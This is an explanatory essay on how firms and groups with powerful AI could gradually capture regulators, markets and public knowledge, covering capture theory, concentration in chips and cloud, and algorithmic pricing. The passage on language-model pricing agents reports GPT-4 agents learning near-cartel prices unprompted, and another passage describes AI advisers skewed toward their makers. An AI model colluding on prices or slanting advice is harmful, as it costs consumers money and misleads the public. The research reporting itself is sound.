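# How AI-Equipped Firms and Groups Could Gradually Capture Economic and Public Institutions

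## What does it mean for an AI-equipped firm or group to capture an institution?

An institution is captured when a narrow actor's influence leads it to repeatedly serve that actor instead of the people it exists to serve. Economists and political scientists have long applied the word "capture" to companies and the agencies that regulate them. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now ask whether firms or groups with powerful AI systems could capture regulators, legislatures, markets and sources of public knowledge step by step, without a coup or a physical breakthrough such as a new weapon. Here, an AI-augmented actor is a firm, group or person whose capacity to act has grown greatly through AI systems it controls or has privileged access to. A captured institution may look much as it did before. It keeps its name and staff, and any elections for its members continue.

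In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises securities firms, let the major investment banks use their own internal models to calculate their net capital, the cushion a firm holds against losses. The banks could then borrow more. In exchange, the SEC gained new oversight powers, which went essentially unused, according to Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). Officials assessing a bank's safety therefore started from a number the bank had produced. An agency could come to depend on an AI company in the same way, by relying on the company's own safety tests or on a forecasting system rented from it. The agency may lack the computers and staff to repeat the work.

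Whether the SEC was captured depends on how one defines capture. Kwak, a legal scholar, hesitates to say it was, because a bad outcome does not prove a bad policy, and before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 people could argue in good faith that lighter rules would make credit cheaper.

### Capture of regulators, laws and beliefs

The strictest definition comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define regulatory capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interest. Applying this definition requires stating what the public interest is, in a form that evidence could contradict. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking it from the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have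 upheld. The industry must also have pushed for the change knowingly. Showing that a rule benefits an industry is not enough, because the benefit could come from coincidence, official error or a rule that serves everybody. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, because they think observers allege capture far too readily.

The closest Carpenter and Moss come to a proven example of capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the now abolished agency that controlled entry into the American airline business. At a Senate hearing in 1975, a Justice Department official testified that regulators with broad discretion had generally used it in favour of the companies they regulated. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find the evidence of the airlines' intent and action insufficient. They also distinguish between weak and strong capture. Under weak capture, an industry's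 influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were removed, or if a new policy and a new agency replaced it.

State capture happens further up, where laws are made. The idea comes from a World Bank study of the formerly communist countries, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann's *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (2000). *State Capture in Transition*, which Hellman and Kaufmann later wrote for a South African commission of inquiry, distinguishes it from administrative corruption. A firm that bribes an inspector to overlook a rule commits administrative corruption, whatever the size of the bribe, while a firm that pays politicians to write the rule in its favour engages in state capture. The evidence in the 2000 study came from a 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms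 in 22 countries. Where capture was widespread, firms that paid to shape the rules grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to report that their property rights had become more secure. But the business sector as a whole grew somewhat less than half as fast as in countries with little capture. These correlations rest on managers' own answers, and a fast-growing firm may simply have had more money to spend on officials. Still, one would expect this combination of private gain and general loss if the firms that paid were rigging the rules.

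The first definition of state capture required an illicit payment. Hellman and Kaufmann have since argued that capture can often be legal, through lobbying and campaign finance for example, because an elite that shapes the law also shapes what counts as corruption. This broader definition matters for AI companies because their dealings with governments are mostly lawful. R4D, a development organisation, illustrates how influence can outlast a government with a story about a palace chef who had cooked for many heads of state. He supposedly explained that his menus hardly varied because the dinner guests stayed the same when the president changed.

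Capture need not involve money. Kwak uses the term cultural capture for influence that works through officials' unspoken assumptions about the world. According to Kwak, regulators tend to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people with higher status, and people in their social circle. Experiments support the underlying psychology. In one study, members of a Swiss army training programme trusted their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, participants offered more money to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz. Kwak also gives an example from regulation. In 2010, staff from the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution, where a company executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you,"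 replied the person, who worked for the bank's existing regulator. Kwak concedes that usually nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, since any belief has several possible causes.

Epistemic capture is control over what people and institutions know, believe or can check. It is broader than cultural capture, which concerns only what officials believe. The social theorist Shoshana Zuboff gave an early version of the argument in *The Coup We Are Not Talking About* (2021), published in the *New York Times*. Zuboff describes an "epistemic coup" that begins when companies treat people's lives as free raw material, extract data about their behaviour and declare the data private property. The companies then claim the authority to decide who knows, and defend it with their control of critical information systems. "Coup" is a polemical word, since no government was overthrown,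 but the underlying point is sound enough, because a public that cannot see a company's data is poorly placed to dispute how the company uses it.

### From influence to entrenchment

Influence, dominance, capture and entrenchment are easy to confuse, so a hypothetical example may help. Suppose a company sells the software a tax authority uses to choose whom to audit. The company has influence when it argues in a public consultation for looser rules on such software and the ministry listens to both the company and its critics. It has dominance if its product is so good that it wins nearly every contract in the country, though the authority may still choose audits exactly as the law intends. Capture begins when the authority repeatedly favours the company at taxpayers' expense because of the company's hold over it. The company's position is entrenched once ordinary remedies stop working: the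 officials who could do the job by hand have left, no rival can read the records, and a new minister cannot end the contract without halting tax collection.

These conditions do not have to occur in that order. A small trade association can capture a licensing board without dominating any market, and a dominant firm may never capture an institution. However, economic capture, which works through wealth, market power or dependence on an indispensable supplier, tends to start from dominance, and firms' present dominance is modest. Rose Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, that no company's earnings amount to even 1 per cent of world output.

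In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define the most extreme outcomes, which are worse than a captured tax authority. A case must meet all three components of their definition.

- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, which they define, after the sociologist Max Weber, as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist. Better models, more hardware or a favourable market structure could each supply the advantage.
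- The actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people severely, whether politically, economically, by force or through control of what they know.
- The disempowerment becomes part of the structure of society and reinforces itself, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Most commercial success involves only the first component. The captured tax authority goes further, but it falls well short of the extreme case, in which a majority is disempowered. Captures of single institutions could accumulate towards that extreme. This is the concern of the gradual disempowerment thesis, which holds that people could lose influence through many small steps of AI adoption.

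Hadshar describes three routes to concentrated power. In a power grab, an actor uses AI to seize an existing institution, for instance through a military coup with automated weapons. Economic forces could make some actors so rich that they can sway institutions or bypass them. Epistemic interference erodes most people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate in their own interests. Gradual capture by human firms and groups follows the economic and epistemic routes. It excludes coups and scenarios in which AI systems take power for themselves.

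Hadshar calls the epistemic route the least well studied of the three and doubts that it would lead to extreme concentration on its own. She worries more about combinations of routes. In a scenario she invented, a president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. A government council that runs on one company's systems produces economic models that predict collapse if he blocks it. The public's AI advisers, mostly built by the same two companies, argue that the merger serves the national interest, and the proposal fails without anyone seizing power.

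Her discussion of such advisers also exposes a gap in the older definitions. An AI system might favour its maker because the maker trained it to, or because nobody thought carefully about how the training would skew it. Carpenter and Moss require intent, so their definition would exclude the second case. The broader sense of capture includes it, since the actor's influence need only explain the pattern, but this also makes false accusations easier.

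### Training, running and steering an AI model

Most of these AI systems are built on large language models, programs that take in text, and often images or sound, and produce text or computer code. A company trains a model by feeding enormous amounts of text through a network of numbers, called parameters or weights, while a procedure adjusts the numbers until the network predicts the text well. Further training rewards the answers and conduct the company wants. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so even the developer has to test a model to learn what it will do, and outsiders with less access can test less.

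Running a model means using its trained weights to answer a question or do a job. With enough hardware, thousands of copies of the same model can run at once. Training and running models both require compute, meaning chips and data centres, which few companies supply. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

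A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can raise the price, change the model's behaviour or cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, so anyone with enough compute can run the model, modify it and keep it. Customers may not get access to the best models, since companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public, according to 80,000 Hours.

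An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a firm's files, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A system prompt is the instructions that the operator of a service places before the user's conversation, usually hidden from the user. The operator can edit it to change what a chatbot recommends or declines to discuss for every user at once, without retraining the model.

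### The people whose cooperation power used to require

AI agents matter for capture because an organisation that uses them in place of employees has fewer people to persuade. Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Hadshar argues that leaders have had to persuade such workforces that the enterprise was good, or at least acceptable. People who are not persuaded can resign, work slowly, strike or talk to a journalist.

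Stead and Hobbs apply the argument both to the people around a leader and to the general public. Heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, and company leaders on boards and executives, any of whom could turn against them. Loyal AI systems could let a leader act without these people's support. Ordinary people have kept a stake in their societies because the powerful needed their labour, custom, military service and cooperation in government. Automation could reduce each of these needs.

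Earlier technology also shifted power. The printing press helped move it from the church to city merchants, and factory machines moved it from landowners to capitalists. But factory owners still needed workers, who could walk out. AI differs because it might replace many kinds of labour at once, including the clerical, legal and managerial work through which institutions run. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further and argue that some AI systems now exercise power themselves, and that policymakers should treat them as a fourth actor in society beside people, states and enterprises. They are describing what the systems do and make no claim about consciousness. Their framing reflects how hard it is to trace an automated decision to any one person. It is less helpful for studying capture, because it draws attention away from the people who choose the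 training, pay for the compute and write the system prompt.

The cooperation argument has weak points. An organisation can need workers without needing their informed consent, as when secrecy kept most of the Manhattan Project's employees from knowing what they were building. It is also unclear how far AI will replace workers. In a survey Hadshar cites, leading AI researchers gave even odds that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047, but gave even odds to the automation of all occupations only by 2116. However, the check that workers provide could weaken without full automation, because it often depends on a few people, such as the auditor who queries a figure or the official who must sign an order. An organisation could automate their jobs while keeping most of its staff.

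## How could AI give a firm an economic lead that lasts?

Training a frontier model costs a great deal, but serving each additional user costs little, so the average cost per user falls as the number of users grows. A $1 billion training run costs $100 per user if 10 million people use the model, and $1 per user if a billion do. A developer with 10 million users would have to charge far more than one with a billion, or lose money, even if its model were just as good.

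Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that one model can edit text, check computer code and plan holidays, so its developer can spread the cost of building it over many industries. They also cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled every year over the previous 15 years. If the cost of keeping up grows faster than the available revenue, the market can support fewer and fewer developers. But revenue is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra leave open which will grow faster. In the price data of *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a 10 per cent higher training cost was associated with a price only about 4 per cent higher, which is consistent with developers spreading the cost over more users.

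Digital platforms such as social networks went through years of heavy losses before only a few companies were left. Korinek and Vipra attribute that outcome to economies of scale, network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join), user data and users' reluctance to switch. Network effects are weaker for AI models, since a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. User data helps a developer improve its model, but it is not the main source of improvement. In the simulations of *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a strong enough data effect turns a market of several competing firms into a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that the effect can favour firms that are behind, if each additional batch of data is worth much less than the one before. Both results are theoretical, and which one applies depends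 on how fast the value of extra data falls.

### Keeping the best model in-house

A developer can use its best model to write code and run experiments for the next one, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A lab with a better model than its rivals makes faster progress, so its lead widens as long as further progress does not become harder too quickly. A model that could improve itself without human help might put its owner far enough ahead to have a monopoly.

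A firm's lead widens most if rivals cannot use its model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine what could happen when a company deploys a model only internally. An obvious use for the model is automating the work of AI researchers, who are these companies' scarcest and most valuable workers. Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" dynamic, and they argue that companies may cut back outside access to their best systems to gain a competitive advantage. But a company that did so would lose sales it needs to pay for its next training run. Outsiders would struggle to detect the change because companies publish little about their internal use of AI.

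Selective access is a milder version of the same thing. OpenAI let certain companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, use GPT-4 early, which Korinek and Vipra think gave them an advantage over their competitors. Such a head start matters more the further the new model is ahead of what everyone else can buy.

The feedback loop may not be strong enough to produce a lasting lead. Writing code faster does not give a lab more chips to run experiments on. Every leading lab can also use its own models this way, so they may all speed up together.

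### Concentration in chips, chipmaking and cloud

Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to measure how concentrated a market is. They square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the squares. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 3.3 in this example. In 2023 the US authorities lowered their threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800.

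Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each step in producing AI and found that concentration rises steeply towards the physical inputs. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, scores 4,174, because three companies make all of it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that step scores 10,000.

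Nvidia designs most AI chips, but its share depends on what is counted. A Wells Fargo report from February 2024, cited by Korinek and Vipra, gave it 98 per cent of the market for graphics processors in data centres. Broader counts of AI chips give lower figures, such as the 83 per cent that Stead and Hobbs report and the 86 per cent in Akimitsu's paper, which comes from analysts' estimates. Epoch AI warns in its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, that chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales and that most of its own estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. In China, where US export controls have restricted Nvidia's sales, its share has fallen to 55 per cent from a claimed 95 per cent before the controls, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Tom's Hardware reported. Huawei has nearly 20 per cent of that market.

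Nvidia does not manufacture its chips and relies mainly on TSMC. TrendForce, the research firm usually cited for market shares in contract chipmaking, put TSMC at 72 per cent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from the 62 per cent reported for the second quarter of 2024 in Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Leads Foundry Market with 62% Share in Q2*. Counterpoint Research, which defines the market slightly differently, gives 73 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. The shares of the ten largest manufacturers listed in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) give an HHI of about 5,070, of which TSMC accounts for 4,956. TSMC still has competitors at the leading edge. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought chips made with the newest, 2-nanometre process to market before TSMC did.

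Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 63 per cent of the cloud computing market in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*. Heise's *Cloud Market* gives Synergy's earlier figures, 61 per cent in 2023 and 62 per cent in 2024. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which also uses Synergy data, puts the share at 67 per cent, four points higher than three quarters earlier. Synergy's chief analyst describes quarterly shifts as minimal, so the 63 and 67 per cent figures may not cover quite the same spending.

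Cloud revenue is only a rough guide to who owns the chips that run AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, mostly in chips it designed itself, and all Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Stead and Hobbs claim that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI compute. That looks too high for ownership, given that all five companies together own 71 per cent, and is closer to the three companies' share of cloud revenue.

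How concentration is measured matters even more for the models themselves. Akimitsu's score of 1,150 comes from OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many different models, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* gives 2,086 for early 2026 and calls the market moderately concentrated, although that score is above the current 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. The score was 4,558 in early 2023 and fell as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent.

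| Market | Leading share | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use through OpenRouter, July 2026 | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | Akimitsu |
| Language-model services, early 2026 | 34% (OpenAI) | 2,086 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| Cloud infrastructure, 2025 | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2025 | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | Akimitsu |
| Contract chipmaking, late 2025 | 70% (TSMC) | about 5,070 | own calculation from Evertiq |
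| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | Akimitsu |

A high index does not prove that a firm can exploit its customers. The firm may have won its share by being better, and the index is misleading if economists define the market too broadly or too narrowly. Akimitsu argues that defining the market is less of a problem here, because a chipmaker has few or no substitutes for a step like lithography.

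A supplier can also have power without charging high prices. If an input accounts for a thousandth of a product's cost, doubling the input's price adds only 0.1 per cent to that cost, but withholding the input could stop production altogether. China makes about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and in 2024 it banned exports of gallium to the United States. The ability to refuse supply probably matters more for capture than high prices do, because a supplier can use it to bargain when a customer or a government wants something the supplier would rather not give.

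### Suppliers that own part of their customers

Several of the companies that sell compute to AI labs have also invested in them. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have invested in Anthropic, which gets most of its compute from them. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models, could use this leverage to "strangle" OpenAI.

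So far that has not happened. OpenAI now also gets compute from Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) cites an April 2026 press report that describes OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as "transactional, not exclusive". A large customer that other suppliers want can evidently loosen its tie to one supplier, though a small lab might not be able to.

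Nvidia's investment in OpenAI shows how hard these deals are to interpret from outside. The two companies signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion. In February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive said the sum had never been a commitment, and the press reported that the company was close to investing about $20 billion. Critics call such deals circular because a lab can spend a supplier's investment on the supplier's own products, which raises the supplier's sales. This may be an ordinary way to finance a fast-growing customer, but it may also let a few suppliers decide which labs can afford to keep competing. OpenAI has also used investment to hold back rivals. In its October 2024 funding round, it insisted that investors, including Nvidia, not fund its competitors.

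Large technology companies have also absorbed labs without buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon struck a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy". Competition authorities have taken an interest in whether they are disguised takeovers.

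Cen and colleagues tried to map all such ties. They used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, dated November 2022 to October 2026. The best-connected tenth of companies accounted for 80 per cent of the ties between companies. They conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The top tenth's share has drifted upwards since the end of 2023, but so has the reciprocal of the HHI, which suggests that activity was spreading over more companies. They also count reported relationships without weighting them by the sums involved, and they began their search from 36 model developers, so well-known companies are overrepresented.

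### How contestable is the lead?

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market that GPT-4 led by a wide margin. By November 2024, 16 labs had produced models that beat the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers. The top model then had only about a 55 per cent chance of beating the runner-up on a given request. Anthropic held first place in March 2024, and Google took it in August before OpenAI regained it. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can challenge the leaders. That much spending is hard to fund, and it becomes harder as training costs rise.

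Open-weight models limit what leading AI developers can charge, since a dissatisfied customer can run one instead. In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed models by about a year. By late 2025, it put the average gap at about three months, using a composite of many benchmarks. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

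There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this check. First, the measured gap compares open models with closed models that companies have released, so a lab that kept its best system to itself would be further ahead than the comparison shows. Second, publishing weights is a business decision. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it had entered the market late and its first model was well below the frontier. A company that took the lead would have less reason to publish its weights.

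The price of using AI models has fallen fast. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent within 20 months of launching GPT-4. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a standard knowledge test fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (word fragments) in about two years. In 2024 many observers thought the leading labs were barely covering the cost of running their models.

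Falling prices are good evidence of competition today, but weaker evidence that it will last. If investors expect one or two labs to earn monopoly profits later, they will fund low prices now. Platform companies likewise lost money for years because each hoped to be the survivor. Prices that stayed low after several labs had left the market would be more reassuring.

### Models, chips or distribution

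The lead in AI models has often passed from one firm to another, and customers can in principle switch models. Chips are harder to replace. Matching TSMC or ASML would take many years and enormous sums, and American antitrust authorities can do little about manufacturers in Taiwan and the Netherlands. However, a chipmaker has less direct influence over the institutions that might be captured, because it does not see a ministry's files or decide what a chatbot tells voters.

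Control of distribution, meaning the products through which people reach a model, can also help a firm keep its lead. Google and Microsoft have built their models into email and office software that companies already use. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how a customer adapts its data, security procedures and staff skills to one supplier's products, which makes switching expensive. It also points out that models which seem to compete may run on the same cloud or the same chips, so customers who choose between them can still depend on the same supplier.

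A model developer can also compete with its own customers. *The Inference Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper, formally models a company that sells access to its AI model to makers of applications while offering an application of its own. Such a company could hold back its rivals without raising its price, for example by giving them slower service or keeping the best features for itself. The paper assumes a single supplier, although businesses could choose among three major ones in April 2026. It argues that many customers depend on one supplier in practice because they have built their products around a particular model's features.

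Integration can also help customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) weighs two effects of merging a model developer with a company that deploys its model. The merged firm pays no licence fee for the model, so it gains more from adapting it to its work. But it loses the option of switching to a newcomer whose model may be cheaper to adapt. Which effect is larger depends on how good the alternatives are.

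On this evidence, companies that combine several layers of the AI business have the most durable position. Google designs its own AI chips, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, develops frontier models and reaches users through its search engine, browser and phones. A new lab with a better model would still need chips and a way to reach those users.

Competition authorities have concentrated on partnerships and distribution. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled on remedies for Google's illegal monopoly in search. He barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, browser or Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. He declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because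 AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. The Google ruling is meant to stop a company from extending an existing monopoly into a new market, and the European investigation addresses the same concern.

### Companies that only use AI

Most companies buy AI rather than build it. If every firm in an industry can buy the same model, none gains a lasting advantage from it, and competition passes much of the benefit on to customers. To keep a lead, a firm needs something its rivals cannot buy as easily, such as private data or the staff and money to reorganise the business.

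Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 41 per cent of enterprises with at least 250 employees used some form of AI in 2024, compared with 11 per cent of those with 10 to 49 employees. The gap already existed in 2017, when fewer than 6 per cent of US firms used AI but most very large firms did, according to a Census Bureau survey analysed in *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2024). Such surveys count a company that tries a chatbot the same as one that rebuilds its operations around AI, so they may miss the differences that matter most.

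It is less clear that adoption raises profits. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured American companies' investment in AI by the number of AI-skilled workers they employed. Companies that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value. The largest firms accounted for most of this growth, and their industries became more concentrated. But the data mostly predate generative AI, and promising companies may have found it easier to hire AI specialists. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, only 39 per cent of respondents reported any effect of AI on their company's operating profit, and most of those put it below 5 per cent.

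Evidence is mixed on whether AI helps weaker performers catch up. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied the staged introduction of an AI assistant among more than 5,000 customer-support agents. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most and the best gained little, which suggests that AI could help weaker firms catch up. But Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya and found that an AI adviser had no average effect on business results. Owners who were already doing well gained, while those who were struggling did worse.

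### Pricing algorithms

Companies can also use AI to charge more, which could raise profits for all competitors even if they all have the same tool. Competition law prohibits firms from agreeing to keep prices high, but usually not from arriving at high prices independently by watching each other. Economists long thought high prices were hard to sustain this way with more than a few sellers, because each gains by undercutting the rest.

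*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs could learn to collude. It simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products and each set its prices with a program that used a technique called Q-learning. In each round, each program chose one of 15 prices based on both firms' last prices. The options ranged from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. Each program kept a running estimate of the long-term profit from each choice. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random, less and less often as the simulation went on. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

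Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain, Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN), where π is the average profit the firms earned, πN is what they would earn under normal competition and πM is what they would earn by jointly acting as a monopolist. A value of 0 means normal competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The average gain was about 0.85 with two firms, but fell to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

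To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. Undercutting therefore cost a firm more in later profits than it gained immediately, and human cartels deter cheating in much the same way.

The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to stabilize, which would take almost a century for a shop that changed its prices every hour. Companies could train the programs in a simulation first, but what they learned there might fail against a real competitor using different software.

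German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them around 2017, and the government collects every station's price changes. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. They also predicted each station's decision from adoption by other stations of the same brand, to reduce the risk that stations had adopted the software because their margins were already changing.

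Margins rose by about 9 per cent on average at stations that adopted the software, but stations without a nearby competitor saw no increase. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by about 28 per cent when both adopted it, but did not rise when only one did. The increase took about a year to appear. This pattern fits programs that gradually learned not to undercut each other, although the researchers could not inspect the software to confirm it. Better demand prediction alone should have raised margins at stations without competitors too.

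Language models make the long training period unnecessary. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 pricing agents into a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. Every round, each agent received the price history and its own notes, wrote a plan and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within 300 rounds, pairs of agents settled on prices well above the competitive level.

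The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Agents told to avoid anything that undermined profitability set higher prices and earned higher profits than agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more. Their written plans also more often expressed concern about starting a price war. A manager could therefore get near-cartel prices from an innocent-looking instruction, without intending to and without leaving evidence of an agreement. This is less certain to happen with many sellers, changing costs and a mixture of models.

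RealPage, an American company that sells rent-setting software to landlords, has been the main legal test so far. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that its software recommended rents to competing landlords using private data on rents and leases that those landlords supplied. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that this cost tenants in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month. RealPage denied wrongdoing and argued that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

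In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement. RealPage would stop using competing landlords' current private data to recommend rents, and any of their private data it used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. It would also accept a court-appointed monitor, but would pay no fine and admit no liability. Several large landlords settled separately.

The RealPage case was easier for prosecutors than a case resembling the Calvano experiment would be, because the landlords had shared private information through a common supplier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, requires some kind of agreement. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 makes it easier to bring cases over shared pricing algorithms and forbids companies from coercing others into adopting an algorithm's recommended price. Neither law clearly covers competitors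 who choose their software separately and let it learn to keep prices high.

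## What happens to governments when income moves from workers to the owners of AI?

A company with a lasting lead in AI would collect money that used to go to others, including some that used to be paid as wages. This would lower the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, such as shareholders and landlords. Governments in rich countries raise about half their revenue from income tax and social security contributions, which fall mostly on wages. If wages shrank relative to profits, these governments would depend more on companies and less on workers for revenue.

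Several writers think that governments would then have less reason to serve ordinary citizens. Their argument has five steps.

1. AI systems do work more cheaply than employees, so firms hire fewer people or pay them less.
2. The labour share falls, and the owners of AI models, chips and other capital receive more of the national income.
3. Taxes come increasingly from companies, perhaps from only a few of them.
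4. Strikes do less damage, and people who refuse to pay tax cost the government less.
5. Rulers gain less from providing schools, courts and health care, and risk less by neglecting them.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument. It argues that states and companies look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they affect who holds power, by voting or by threatening the regime. A state that taxes a varied economy earns more when its citizens are more productive, so it builds schools and roads and protects property. Employers respond to similar incentives. Silicon Valley companies have offered programmers free gourmet meals and laundry service because rivals could hire them away.

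AI that could replace most labour would remove governments' financial reason to invest in their citizens. Drago and Laine reject the objection that people will always want humans for some jobs. They reply that parents may prefer a human teacher, but a government that earns nothing from educated workers has no incentive to fund the school. This reply is incomplete, because parents who vote can demand schools whether or not the state profits from them. The argument therefore depends on whether citizens can keep their political power after losing their economic power.

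In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an essay without a formal model, Carvalho (2025) argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries accepted democracy and public welfare partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories, and partly because they needed healthy, educated workers. Such an arrangement lasts only if concessions hurt the elite less than unrest and a worse workforce would. AI could change that by making workers unnecessary and dissent easier to suppress. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the purchases helped to quell it.

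Owners of capital would need fewer workers even if anyone could buy AI cheaply, so this danger does not depend on a few firms controlling it. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. In its most extreme form, rich families use robots to produce everything they want, which leaves the state no transactions to tax.

That version requires a breakthrough in general-purpose robotics. Without such robots, nurses, electricians and dockworkers keep their bargaining power. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a 62 per cent pay rise over six years. AI that works only through computers would weaken office workers' bargaining power first.

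### When capital replaces labour

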